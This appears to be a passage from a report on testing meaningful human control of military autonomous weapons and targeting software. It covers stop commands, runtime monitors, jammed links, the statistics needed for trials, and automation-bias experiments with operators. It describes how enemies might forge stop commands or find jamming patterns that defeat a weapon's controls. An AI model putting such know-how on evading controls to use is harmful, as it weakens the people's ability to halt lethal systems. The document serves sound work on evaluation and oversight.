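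For the testing stage, the AutoPractices Project asks for precise metrics in varied scenarios, and warns that staff may work through a legal and ethical checklist merely to get a system delivered. Testers should be able to conclude that the system should not be deployed at all. They should also check whether the interface gives operators enough information to understand the system without being overwhelmed. These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on the contributors' experience, not on trials that compared practices. The project's toolkit gives no figures, so it is more useful for deciding what a requirement should cover than for setting the pass mark.

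### Standards from ISO, IEC and IEEE

Among documents from the international standards bodies, TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, comes closest to supplying pass marks. ISO/IEC (2024) issued it as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It covers how well people can observe a system's state, how the system changes state, how control passes between the system and a person, the cost of that transfer, and how to verify and validate all this. It applies to every type of organisation, including government agencies, so a defence ministry could adopt it, although its scope does not mention military use. It offers a "basic framework" of principles, characteristics and approaches, so a contract that merely cited it would still have to set specific pass marks, such as how many seconds the operator has to act.

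The idea of a transfer cost is still useful because the time budget above leaves it out. Sometimes the operator needs to take over the steering rather than abort, and for a few seconds neither the person nor the software is fully in charge. If that handover takes six seconds instead of the three allowed for an abort, the total rises from 27 to 30 seconds, which leaves no margin.

In 2024 a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems at IEEE, the engineers' association, published a framework for human decision-making through a system's life. The AutoPractices Project took its nine stages from this framework. The framework is written for military use, but it only maps the points at which people make decisions and sets no thresholds for them. IEEE 7001, the association's 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels that an assessor can test. However, these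 levels measure how well a system explains itself, and a drone could explain itself clearly without obeying any command to stop. A military programme can borrow structure and vocabulary from these documents, but it has to set its own figures for human control.

### Whether control must exist at the moment of force

Before choosing figures, a programme has to decide when people should exercise control, which is disputed. The campaigner Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control", wanted it over each individual attack. Others, including Schraagen, think people can exercise much of their control earlier. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that several delegations at the UN talks have asked for wording that requires human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The United States has opposed any fixed formula.

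The practical case for control beforehand is strong. Boardman and McNeish point out that an enemy may jam the link, an attack may arrive faster than anyone can react, and the systems may be too many or too complex for people to supervise. In such conditions prior control may be the only kind available, and it requires planners to think through the moral and legal contingencies in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for this purpose, which resemble the instructions a patient signs before losing the ability to decide. Restricting autonomous systems so that a person can supervise them need not defeat their purpose, just as brakes do not defeat the purpose of a car. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, nevertheless describes pursuing such systems and then restricting them in this way as seemingly paradoxical.

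Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) makes the fullest argument for prior control. Wood, a philosopher who contributed to AutoPractices, holds that a weapon nobody can recall may still be an extension of its user's will, and so under meaningful human control. He first points out that if people had to control every individual attack directly, armies would have to give up many of the systems that shoot down incoming missiles and would struggle to justify munitions that scatter over an area. Fire-and-forget missiles are another example. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who launches one at an enemy radar. Nobody supervises the missile after that, and the radar may turn out to be on top of a school.

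Wood then uses a thermostat to explain what control consists of. He sets a temperature, and the thermostat runs the heating without further input from him. Suppose a colleague who falls ill in the cold comes to visit, and Wood has forgotten to change the setting. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but it is operating as Wood set it, so it is under his control and the failure is his.

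His military example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can send it to an area without farms or building sites, or use it at night, when tanks are moving but farmers aren't working. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, and load a list of markings that identify what it must never strike. Each limit reduces what can go wrong. If the weapon then destroys every armoured vehicle in that area, it has done what the commander wanted, even though nobody watched the attack.

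Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses. He says that a lack of control is not the reason to reject such weapons, but that he is not arguing for their use.

Critics had already raised most of the objections to Wood's argument, and he discusses them. Human Rights Watch asks for control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that a system under meaningful control must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and that autonomous weapons are not flexible enough to do so. Wood answers that the law has never required this of a weapon, and that a grenade does not respond to reasons either. That is true, but a grenade explodes within seconds of the throw. A weapon that searches for forty minutes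 may strike after the reasons for launching it have lapsed, for example because a bus has pulled up beside the target. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the distance and delay between launch and impact, but whether they can always increase enough remains in dispute.

Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is merely using it negligently. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it is useless as a requirement, because a weapon could pass while its user had no idea whom it would hit. Elsewhere Wood also requires that users can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do and know how to restrict it. Testers can work with that version, but it mostly establishes that somebody is responsible for the outcome, and a responsible person may still be unable to prevent the harm. If nobody can recall a weapon, one part of human control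 is missing, the ability to stop it. Tight limits make up for this only while the scene stays roughly as the planners expected.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) combines the two positions. It proposes first restricting where, when and how AI may be used in safety-critical decisions, and then, wherever its use is acceptable, requiring a person in the loop who has the training and support to oversee it. The paper adds that this person stops being a safeguard once they treat the machine's suggestion as unchallengeable. Wood has the same worry about decision-support software. He argues that because the recommendation comes first, it influences everything the person thinks afterwards, so people may hand over their will to the machine while formally making every decision. If he is right, a commander may have firmer control over an anti-tank weapon that nobody can recall than over targeting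 software whose every proposal needs human approval.

### How the choice changes the trial

If a programme claims that its operators can intervene during an attack, testers need operators, realistic alerts, a link they can degrade, and a way to time responses. If it claims that control comes from limits set beforehand, testers need little of this, because nobody will intervene. They must instead find out whether the weapon stays within its limits, how often it mistakes other objects for targets, and whether planners can predict what will be there when it arrives. The last question is easy to overlook, but one of the NATO examples covers it by requiring that people have enough information to understand the likely future situation while the system acts outside their supervision. To test this, a trial team could give planners surveillance of a real area, have them set the limits, and then compare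 what they expected to be there with what was there.

Prior control can have a numerical pass mark too. Take Wood's anti-tank weapon, and suppose that its planners have checked that no bulldozers or tractors are in the search area. Suppose also that on average one such machine enters every hour by day and every ten hours by night, and that the arrivals are independent of one another. If the average gap between arrivals is *T* and the weapon is active for a time *t*, the chance that at least one machine arrives is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). These figures are illustrative:

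| Time since the planners last looked | Chance of a civilian machine arriving by day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 1.7% |
| 40 minutes | 49% | 6.4% |

A requirement that the chance stay below 2% would allow a ten-minute search at night and forbid the other three missions. The risk starts to grow when the planners last look at the area. If their latest picture is half an hour old at launch, a ten-minute search carries the same risk as a forty-minute one, and the mission fails the requirement. A programme that relies on prior control should therefore limit the age of its surveillance as strictly as the length of its missions.

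The weak point is the arrival rate, because it comes from past observation and war changes people's habits. Farmers who fear being seen from the air by day, for example, may start to plough at night. Testers should therefore check whether planners notice when the pattern in an area has recently changed.

Many weapons will rely on both kinds of control, using an operator who watches while the link lasts and limits that apply throughout. They need both sets of trials, and another in which testers cut the link halfway through a mission. Planners who expect an operator to be watching may set loose limits, which become the only control once the link is lost.

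## Testing whether the machine obeys its controls

Before testers bring in operators, they can check whether the machine obeys a person who does everything right. The main American guide to this work, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), advises government test teams on systems that act physically without continuous human control. It would cover the armed drone from the earlier examples, but it leaves out software that only advises people, so anyone testing Maven would have to adapt it. The department's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for the later trials under realistic conditions, but these do not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

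### Four kinds of evidence

Testers can prove properties of a design mathematically, simulate the system, run its hardware on a test bench, or try the whole machine on a test range. The Department of Defense describes the choice as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations must simplify them, while realistic trials cost so much that testers can run only a few.

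| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every situation that the mathematical model contains | The model matches the finished machine and its surroundings |
| Simulation | How behaviour varies across millions of situations | Simulated sensors, radios and weather behave like real ones |
| Hardware trial on a bench | The real processor and radio respond correctly and in time | The artificial signals resemble those in flight |
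| Live trial | The complete machine works in that place on that day | Later missions will be similar |

The department advises starting with large batches of cheap runs on single components and saving expensive flights for conditions where the result is hard to predict. Testers learn little from a flight they already know the software will fail or easily pass. When a flight contradicts the simulation, the simulation's assumptions are usually wrong, so testers should correct them and run the batch again.

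### Stop and override commands

A stop command has to work in every state the machine can enter, so it is well suited to formal proof. Suppose a drone's controller has 20 modes, such as searching and attacking, and each can combine with five conditions of the radio link and four of the weapon, making 400 states. In model checking, a computer follows every possible sequence of steps between these states and reports any in which a stop command fails to end the attack. It might find that the drone discards a command that arrives during the tenth of a second when it is switching targets, a fault that 500 test flights could easily miss.

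Such a proof covers the controller's design. It assumes that the command reaches the controller and that the drone's control surfaces then move. The Department of Defense names cost, scale and complex interactions with the physical world as the limits of formal methods. Better tools can ease the first two, but a proof about software cannot ensure that an actuator will move.

Testers need to measure timing in bench trials on the drone's own processor under its heaviest load. A command that takes 50 milliseconds on an idle computer may take much longer while the software is tracking thirty vehicles, and a simulation on a fast desktop machine would not show the delay. A few dozen live flights can then confirm that the whole chain works, from the operator pressing the button to the aircraft turning away.

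An override needs a further test because the operator's command may conflict with one from the machine. If the operator orders a left turn while the collision-avoidance software orders a right turn, the designers should have specified which command takes priority. Testers can create that conflict. They should also send forged stop commands, since an enemy who could imitate the operator could call off every attack. Stricter checks on the sender make forgery harder but may delay or reject a genuine command, so testers need to measure accepted forgeries and delayed or rejected genuine commands together.

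### Limits on area and time

A drone's navigation and targeting software may be too complex for engineers to prove anything useful about it, especially if it contains neural networks. In a method called runtime assurance, they leave that software unproved and add a small, simple program, the monitor, to check it during operation. Many times a second, the monitor compares the drone's position, clock and a few other measurements with fixed limits. If the complex software is about to take the drone past a limit, the monitor takes over and runs a simple backup routine, such as turning back and climbing. Engineers can check the monitor and the routine thoroughly because both contain little code.

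The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance, partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour safely, but says that defining the safety boundary is a significant challenge. Even the edge of a search area shows why. If a drone flies straight at the edge at 40 metres per second and the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers 20 metres before it starts to turn. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is speed, *g* is gravity and *θ* is the angle of bank, so a turn at 45 degrees carries the drone another 163 metres forward. Adding 20 metres for error in the drone's measured position means the monitor must step in about 200 metres before the edge. Keeping that margin around a square five kilometres across would put about 15% of the area off limits to the drone. A tailwind of 15 metres per second would carry the drone more than 100 metres further,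 so a monitor that engineers had proved correct for still air would let it cross the edge.

Simulation is the practical way to try thousands of combinations of speed, wind and angle. On a bench, engineers can feed the navigation receiver false satellite signals and check whether the monitor detects that the reported position no longer makes sense. For live flights, testers can draw the boundary well inside the test range, so a drone that crosses it endangers nobody.

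Time limits are simpler, but they can fail in odd ways. If the processor restarts in the nineteenth minute of a twenty-minute mission, the drone may start counting again from zero. Testers can find this fault cheaply in bench trials by cutting the power at chosen moments.

### Limits on targets, and what a monitor cannot assess

A monitor can check a target's label against a list of permitted targets, but the label comes from the neural network that the monitor is supposed to restrain. If tanks are on the list and the network labels a bulldozer as a tank, the attack goes ahead. A second network using different sensors would catch some of these errors, but it would be as hard to prove correct as the first, and the same mud or camouflage might defeat both.

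Formal proof offers little help because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of how a tank looks to a camera, so testers have to count errors instead. The Department of Defense requires an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data, includes unfamiliar examples and stays hidden from the developers. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a network to fit a smaller computer, since laboratory results from the full-sized version may not hold for the compressed version used in flight.

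A target can be correctly labelled and still be unlawful to attack. A military truck may be carrying prisoners, and an attack on a real command post may be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Callahan accepts that no simple accuracy score can settle this. He would test planning software by giving it tactical problems and checking whether it proposes a smaller munition or another angle of attack to spare a nearby school. That could reveal poor planning before the software is fielded, but it does not give a monitor anything to measure in flight.

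The Department of Defense says that runtime monitors can guard against decisions that break the rules of engagement. This is true for rules that can be checked by measurement, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a listed hospital. The department would also accept weaker evidence about the complex software once a validated monitor is on board. That is reasonable for keeping a drone inside its area, but it would be a mistake for choosing targets, where the monitor offers little protection.

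### Lost and jammed links

A complete loss of the radio link is usually easy to test, and designers usually plan for it. Partial failures are harder to test and plan for. Suppose a drone is designed to fly home after two seconds without a message. If jamming lets one message through every 1.9 seconds, the drone will continue its attack even though the operator's video has become useless. An enemy may also send false data over a link that seems healthy.

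Model checking can show that each rule about a lost link leads to a permitted action, provided the designers included partial loss in the model. Simulation can try thousands of patterns of delay and interruption. Engineers can also connect the real radios by cable on a bench and gradually weaken the signal. This tests the equipment but not the effect of hills, buildings or the drone's own wings. Live jamming includes those effects, but it also interferes with other users of the same frequencies, so testers get few chances to do it.

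The Department of Defense recommends automating tests of failures such as a lost network connection and repeating them after every software change. Testers should check that the system reports the fault and either recovers or loses functions gradually. The department's manual also requires operational testers to support safeguards for fielded systems, such as automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The safer mode has to be tested too, because a drone that responds to jamming by flying straight home may lead the enemy to its launch site.

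### Return to manual control

When a person takes over from software, exactly one of them should be in command at every moment. Model checking can establish this for the switching logic. For an aircraft, simulation can then test the handover at thousands of speeds and angles, and a bench trial with the real control stick can expose a mismatch between the stick's position and the software's commands. If the software is holding a hard left turn and the stick is centred, the aircraft may lurch when the person takes over. Live trials are the only full check on how the aircraft responds, and testers can begin them at a height that leaves room to recover.

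The Department of Defense reports a case that shows how much ordinary checks can miss. A team was about to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Experts then applied system-theoretic process analysis, a method that maps which people and components control which others. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, given too early, too late or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time.

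The experts found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between person and software were ambiguous, the manoeuvre meant to make the return to human control safe may have been unsafe, and the protection against flying outside the aircraft's limits was inadequate. These findings are good evidence that the earlier processes had left gaps. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous the gaps were, because the method does not estimate probabilities and its results depend on the analysts' skill. The analysis also costs much less than a crash, which is a strong reason to do it before the first flight.

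### Complete logs

Engineers need a separate record to test a log against. They can feed the system 1,000 known events, such as commands, target detections and sensor faults, and count how many appear in the log with the right time and details. Automated code analysis can show that every path to releasing a weapon includes an instruction to record the release, but not that the record survives. If a drone writes to permanent storage every five seconds, a crash can erase the last five seconds of records, which investigators most want. Bench trials should therefore include cutting the power during a simulated attack and starting a mission with the storage full.

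Replaying the mission from its log is a stricter test. If the same software version makes different decisions when given the recorded inputs, the log probably lacks something that affected the outcome. Simulated missions can supply thousands of logs to replay, but only live flights include the vibration, heat and radio faults that damage real logs.

The Department of Defense wants test versions of a system to record its sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings, and how it reached each decision. These records let testers tell whether a problem came from a coding error, a faulty sensor, or too little training data. The department warns that the volume of data may overwhelm analysts.

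### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each stop command has the same small chance *p* of failing and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, called the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n*. The 500 clean stop commands in the earlier example therefore support a claim of a failure rate below 0.6%. A claim of "below 1%" needs about 300 clean trials, and "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000.

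A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so "below 0.1%" would then take some 4,700 trials. Engineers who find and fix the fault can't simply strike it from the record and keep the old successes, because they have changed the software. Unless they can show that the change leaves the stop function alone, the count starts again. (Language-model agents that change between tests make this problem worse.)

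US rules for rocket launches set a pass mark for a stop system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the systems that destroy a straying rocket to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a failure rate of 0.1%. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Launch companies instead had to build a statistically valid model from the reliability of the parts, allow for storage, transport and maintenance, and look for any single fault that could disable the whole system.

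This approach suits batteries and receivers, which manufacturers can test in large numbers. Software is harder, because a backup computer running the same code will make the same mistake at the same moment. A circular in the Federal Register (2025) offers launch companies a way to satisfy the rules for some termination systems but does not address the software in automatic units. According to the circular, companies typically handle such software under an edition of the Range Safety Group's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard*, which the American test ranges share.

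The 3/*n* rule also fails when trials aren't independent. Suppose a team sends 3,000 stop commands over ten days, 300 a day, and all of them work. If the day's weather and radio conditions entirely determine whether the command works, the team has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 0.1%. Even weak dependence raises the bound substantially. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same day, a standard correction divides the 3,000 trials by 1 + 299 × 0.1, or about 31, which leaves the equivalent of 97 independent trials and a bound of roughly 3%.

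An enemy who adapts causes a deeper problem, because the failure rate then depends on the enemy's choices as well as the machine. If one jamming pattern in 10,000 blocks the stop command, a team that tries 3,000 patterns at random has a 74% chance of missing it. The true failure rate under random jamming is only 0.01%, but an enemy who discovers the pattern will use it every time, raising the rate to 100%. More random trials are a poor defence against this. A team that plays the enemy has a better chance of finding the pattern, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

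### How good results mislead

Testers may choose convenient conditions without meaning to deceive anyone, since calm weather and a clear radio channel make it easier to finish on time. The Department of Defense warns that testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate a system, and estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action could number in the billions or trillions. Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but only 30 of them involved jamming. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% overall but about 10% under jamming, and the second figure is the relevant one if the enemy jams constantly. Programmes also have a motive to overlook this problem. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, finds that American weapon programmes regularly begin with optimistic assumptions about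 how they will perform in tests.

A simulator can produce a million clean runs, but these only put a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. To learn whether the simulator predicts how the real drone behaves, testers must run the same conditions in both and compare the results. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread as well as the average. For example, suppose the drone takes an average of 1.5 seconds to break off in both the simulator and real flights, within its two-second limit. In the simulator the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.05 seconds, and the drone practically never misses the limit. In real flights the standard deviation is 0.3 seconds, and if the times follow a bell curve, the drone misses the limit about 5% of the time.

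Speeding up a simulation can introduce errors, because some control software works properly only in real time. The Department of Defense requires testers to validate simulators that mix real and simulated equipment, paying particular attention to how faithfully the simulators represent the system and its environment. A simulator that matches real results in clear weather may still be inaccurate in smoke, so testers need real data from the conditions in which they intend to rely on it.

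A stop command can also pass every trial and still arrive too late in real use. This can happen if testers always send it early in the attack, or if they record a success when the drone acknowledges the command rather than when it turns away. Suppose a munition dives for ten seconds and needs two seconds to break off. Only commands that arrive in the first eight seconds will work, so a team that always sends the command at second three will record a perfect score. Commands arriving at random moments would succeed about 80% of the time and would reveal the cut-off at second eight, which the time budget needs. If the command takes two seconds to reach the munition, the operator must send it by second six. If the video also arrives four seconds late, the operator must press the button by the time the screen has shown the first two seconds of the dive.

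## Testing operators together with the system

Even a machine that obeys every command needs someone to give the right command in time, so the next trials measure what the operators and the system achieve together, as a human-machine team. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a session on such trials at a summit in Seoul. Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's mistakes, but that testers generally don't check whether people do so. Testers also often overlook cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

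### Designing the trial

The operators in a trial should come from the units that will use the system and have the training those units will get. The software's engineers know its weak points, and professional test crews are probably more alert than the average user, so both groups would catch more errors than the real users would. If half the users will be reservists with two days' training, half the operators in the trial should be too. The operators should also follow wartime procedures, including any rule about when to accept the software's advice.

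Operators perform at their best in a quiet room with one target at a time. A realistic trial copies the pace, interruptions and length of a working shift, including the dull hours. Operators have no time to check the system's outputs when the pace is fast, and they may come to think checking is pointless after a long run of correct outputs.

Testers plant mistakes, called seeded errors, to see whether operators notice them. In targeting software, a seeded error might be a bus labelled as a military truck, a coordinate that is 300 metres off, or a ten-year-old photograph of a building that has since changed hands. Some should be omissions, such as a vehicle that the software fails to report, because operators can overlook a missing report as easily as they can accept bad advice. Others should be in the underlying data, so that the software works as designed but still produces a wrong answer.

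If the software is normally wrong 5% of the time, an operator has to review 200 proposals to see ten errors, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. Raising the error rate to 20% by seeding more errors would cut this to two and a half hours, but operators who see a mistake in every fifth proposal will become suspicious and catch more than they would in service. The ten-hour trial, split over two shifts, gives a more believable result. Testers also need to know the right answer for every proposal, not only those with seeded errors. Otherwise they may mark an operator down for rejecting a proposal containing a real error that they had missed themselves.

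Finally, the trial needs to compare operators using the system with operators working unaided. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven's engineers set out to build "tools that amplify human judgment". Only comparing how well the same people do the same work with and without Maven can show whether the engineers succeeded. Each operator can work both ways, on different but equally hard scenes, and half can start unaided so that practice doesn't favour either method.

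Older accuracy figures for Maven compare the software alone with analysts alone. They don't measure how well analysts did with the software, which commanders needed to know. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and with less than 30% accuracy in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed since then.

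The comparison should cover speed as well as accuracy. Suppose unaided operators judge 20 targets an hour and get 93% right, while aided operators judge 60 an hour and get 94.1% right. The aided operators are slightly more accurate, but they make about 3.5 wrong decisions an hour, compared with 1.4 for the unaided operators.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
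|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong outputs that operators reject or correct, divided by all wrong outputs | An operator who rejects everything scores 100% |
| Correct outputs overruled | Correct outputs that operators reject, divided by all correct outputs | An operator who accepts everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Takeover time | Seconds from the moment the system fails until the operator has working control | An average leaves out operators who never take over |
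| Workload | Ratings on a questionnaire, or performance on a small second task | A low score may mean that the operator has stopped checking |
| Situation awareness | Share of questions that operators answer correctly when testers pause the simulation | Frequent pauses may make operators more attentive |

The first two measures should be considered together, because operators can improve either one at the expense of the other. Testers should measure takeover time from when the system fails, not from when an alarm sounds, because some failures raise no alarm. As with stopping an attack, the trial report should give the share of operators who take over within the time allowed, not their average time.

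Testers commonly measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which operators rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. Automation may not reduce workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings even for cars, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving. Workload ratings help explain a poor result, but testers still need to count the errors operators catch, because an operator may feel calm and well informed while approving a strike on the wrong building.

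### When the more accurate system does worse

Helmer and colleagues point out that software that is 95% reliable can be worse in use than software that is 90% reliable, if operators struggle to correct the first and work well with the second. They give no rates for the operators, so the operator rates in this example are invented.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 95% accurate software | 90% accurate software |
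|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 950 | 900 |
| Correct outputs that operators overrule | 19 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that operators catch | 10 (20%) | 70 (70%) |
| Right decisions by the team | 941 (94.1%) | 961 (96.1%) |

In general, if the software is right with probability *a*, and operators catch a share *c* of its errors and overrule a share *o* of its correct outputs, the team's accuracy is *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This assumes that operators who catch an error then make the right decision. If the operators of the 95% system kept overruling correct outputs at the same rate, they would have to catch 60% of its errors, three times as many as they do, to match the second team's accuracy.

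Operators of the 95% system lower its score, since the software alone would have been right 950 times. They may still be worth keeping. If the outputs are proposals to strike, the operators stop ten wrong strikes but also block 19 justified ones, and a commander may well accept that trade-off. A single accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the trial report should give them separately.

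Becoming more suspicious would make the first team much less accurate unless it also got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Psychologists measure this ability separately from the willingness to reject outputs. A common measure of the ability, *d*′, converts the catch rate and the overruling rate into positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them. It is about 1.2 for the first team and 2.9 for the second. If the first team keeps the same ability but rejects enough outputs to catch 70% of errors, this model predicts that it will also overrule about 25% of correct outputs and that its accuracy will fall to 75%. To catch more errors without overruling more correct outputs, the team needs sharper images, more time or a second source of information.

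Accurate software may itself cause low catch rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A manufacturer that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% should therefore repeat the trial with operators instead of reusing the old catch rate.

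### How many operators are enough

Testers can put software through millions of cases, but Helmer and colleagues say that for most systems, testers might at best be able to recruit tens of people. Seeding many errors in each person's test doesn't make up for having so few people, because how careful a person is affects whether they catch each error, so their results resemble each other.

Suppose 20 operators face ten seeded errors each and catch 140 of the 200, or 70%. If the 200 results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. Now suppose results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2. The correction used earlier for stop commands sent on the same day divides 200 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 71 independent results. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 71), or about 11 points, so the true catch rate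 could plausibly be between 59% and 81%.

The team caught 70% of errors in the trial, which is clearly a failure if the requirement was 90%. The result appears to meet a requirement of 65%, but the trial doesn't settle whether the team does.

| Operators | Seeded errors each | Equivalent independent results | Margin around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 71 | 11 points |
| 20 | 40 | 91 | 9 points |
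| 40 | 10 | 143 | 7.5 points |
| 56 | 10 | 200 | 6 points |

Quadrupling the number of errors each operator faces narrows the margin of error less than doubling the number of operators. With 20 operators, the margin cannot fall below about 9 points, however many errors each one faces. A programme with few operators should report how wide its interval is and set its requirement against the lower end. Helmer and colleagues say that nobody can yet model people's behaviour in a validated way, which is a reason not to substitute simulated operators.

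### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in testing.

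People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching answers after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. The pattern is plausible, but switching is a rough measure of automation bias because someone who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well.

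Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by looking carefully, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public group in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the model's estimates are 8.3% for the cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public group (15.0% to 21.3%). Some cadets had presumably made the same mistake before the advice arrived and had no reason to switch, so the 8.3% figure doesn't mean that cadets caught the other 91.7% of errors.

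The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials (947 of 2,108), and calls this algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of software. This is hard to accept because at least 870 trials involved wrong advice, so people would have had to reject more than three-quarters of the correct advice they received. More probably, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

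In both experiments, people answered before they saw the advice. Software like Maven usually shows its proposal first, which may be more dangerous, as Wood argues. The participants also worked for minutes rather than whole shifts, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists in this kind of task and varies between groups, but a programme can't use them to estimate its own system's catch rate.

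Older research covers what happens when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation in tasks such as controlling drones and air traffic. More automation was correlated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). It was also correlated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Workload tended to fall as automation increased, though results differed between studies.

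The losses after a failure looked much worse when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with a correlation of −0.90. That figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so its exact size means little. But the boundary matters for targeting software, which can work on both sides of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined data on enemy positions in that war and also proposed courses of action, including munitions and directions of attack.

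*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with pilots that supports the same conclusion. It compared manual targeting, full automation, and a shared arrangement in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under the shared arrangement than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving release to the pilot. However, faster responses don't show that pilots would notice if the computer had identified the wrong target.

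Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones. Their doubt is reasonable, since students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and it strengthens the case for trials with real crews. The meta-analysis still gives testers a good reason to make the automation fail during those trials, because a team that performs well with working automation may cope worst of all when it fails.

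### What training and explanations change

The cadets' results are encouraging for training, but they don't isolate its effect. West Point selects its students, and the public sample came from nine countries three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but accept that they can't prove training caused it.

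The cadets switched about twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and relying more on a well-tested system would be sensible in real life. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets' response to it suggests that an overoptimistic test report could lead trained officers to accept more errors.

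A short introduction to AI may backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right about beginners. Practice with failures seems more promising, though none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included it. A crew that has seen the software mistake a school bus for a truck knows a specific error to look for, while a lecture on the limits of AI gives only a general warning.

Neither aircraft experiment tested explanations. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, say that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A sentence such as "vehicle matches known launcher" may reassure operators without giving them anything to check, unless it comes with a link to the original image and its date.

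Programmes can test such changes by giving them to a randomly chosen half of the operators, but small trials will miss moderate benefits. Suppose 20 operators without extra training catch 70% of errors and 20 with it catch 80%. If each operator is shown ten errors and the correlation is the same as before, the margin of error on that ten-point difference is 14 points, so the trial can't rule out that the training had no effect.

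### Patriot and Gaza

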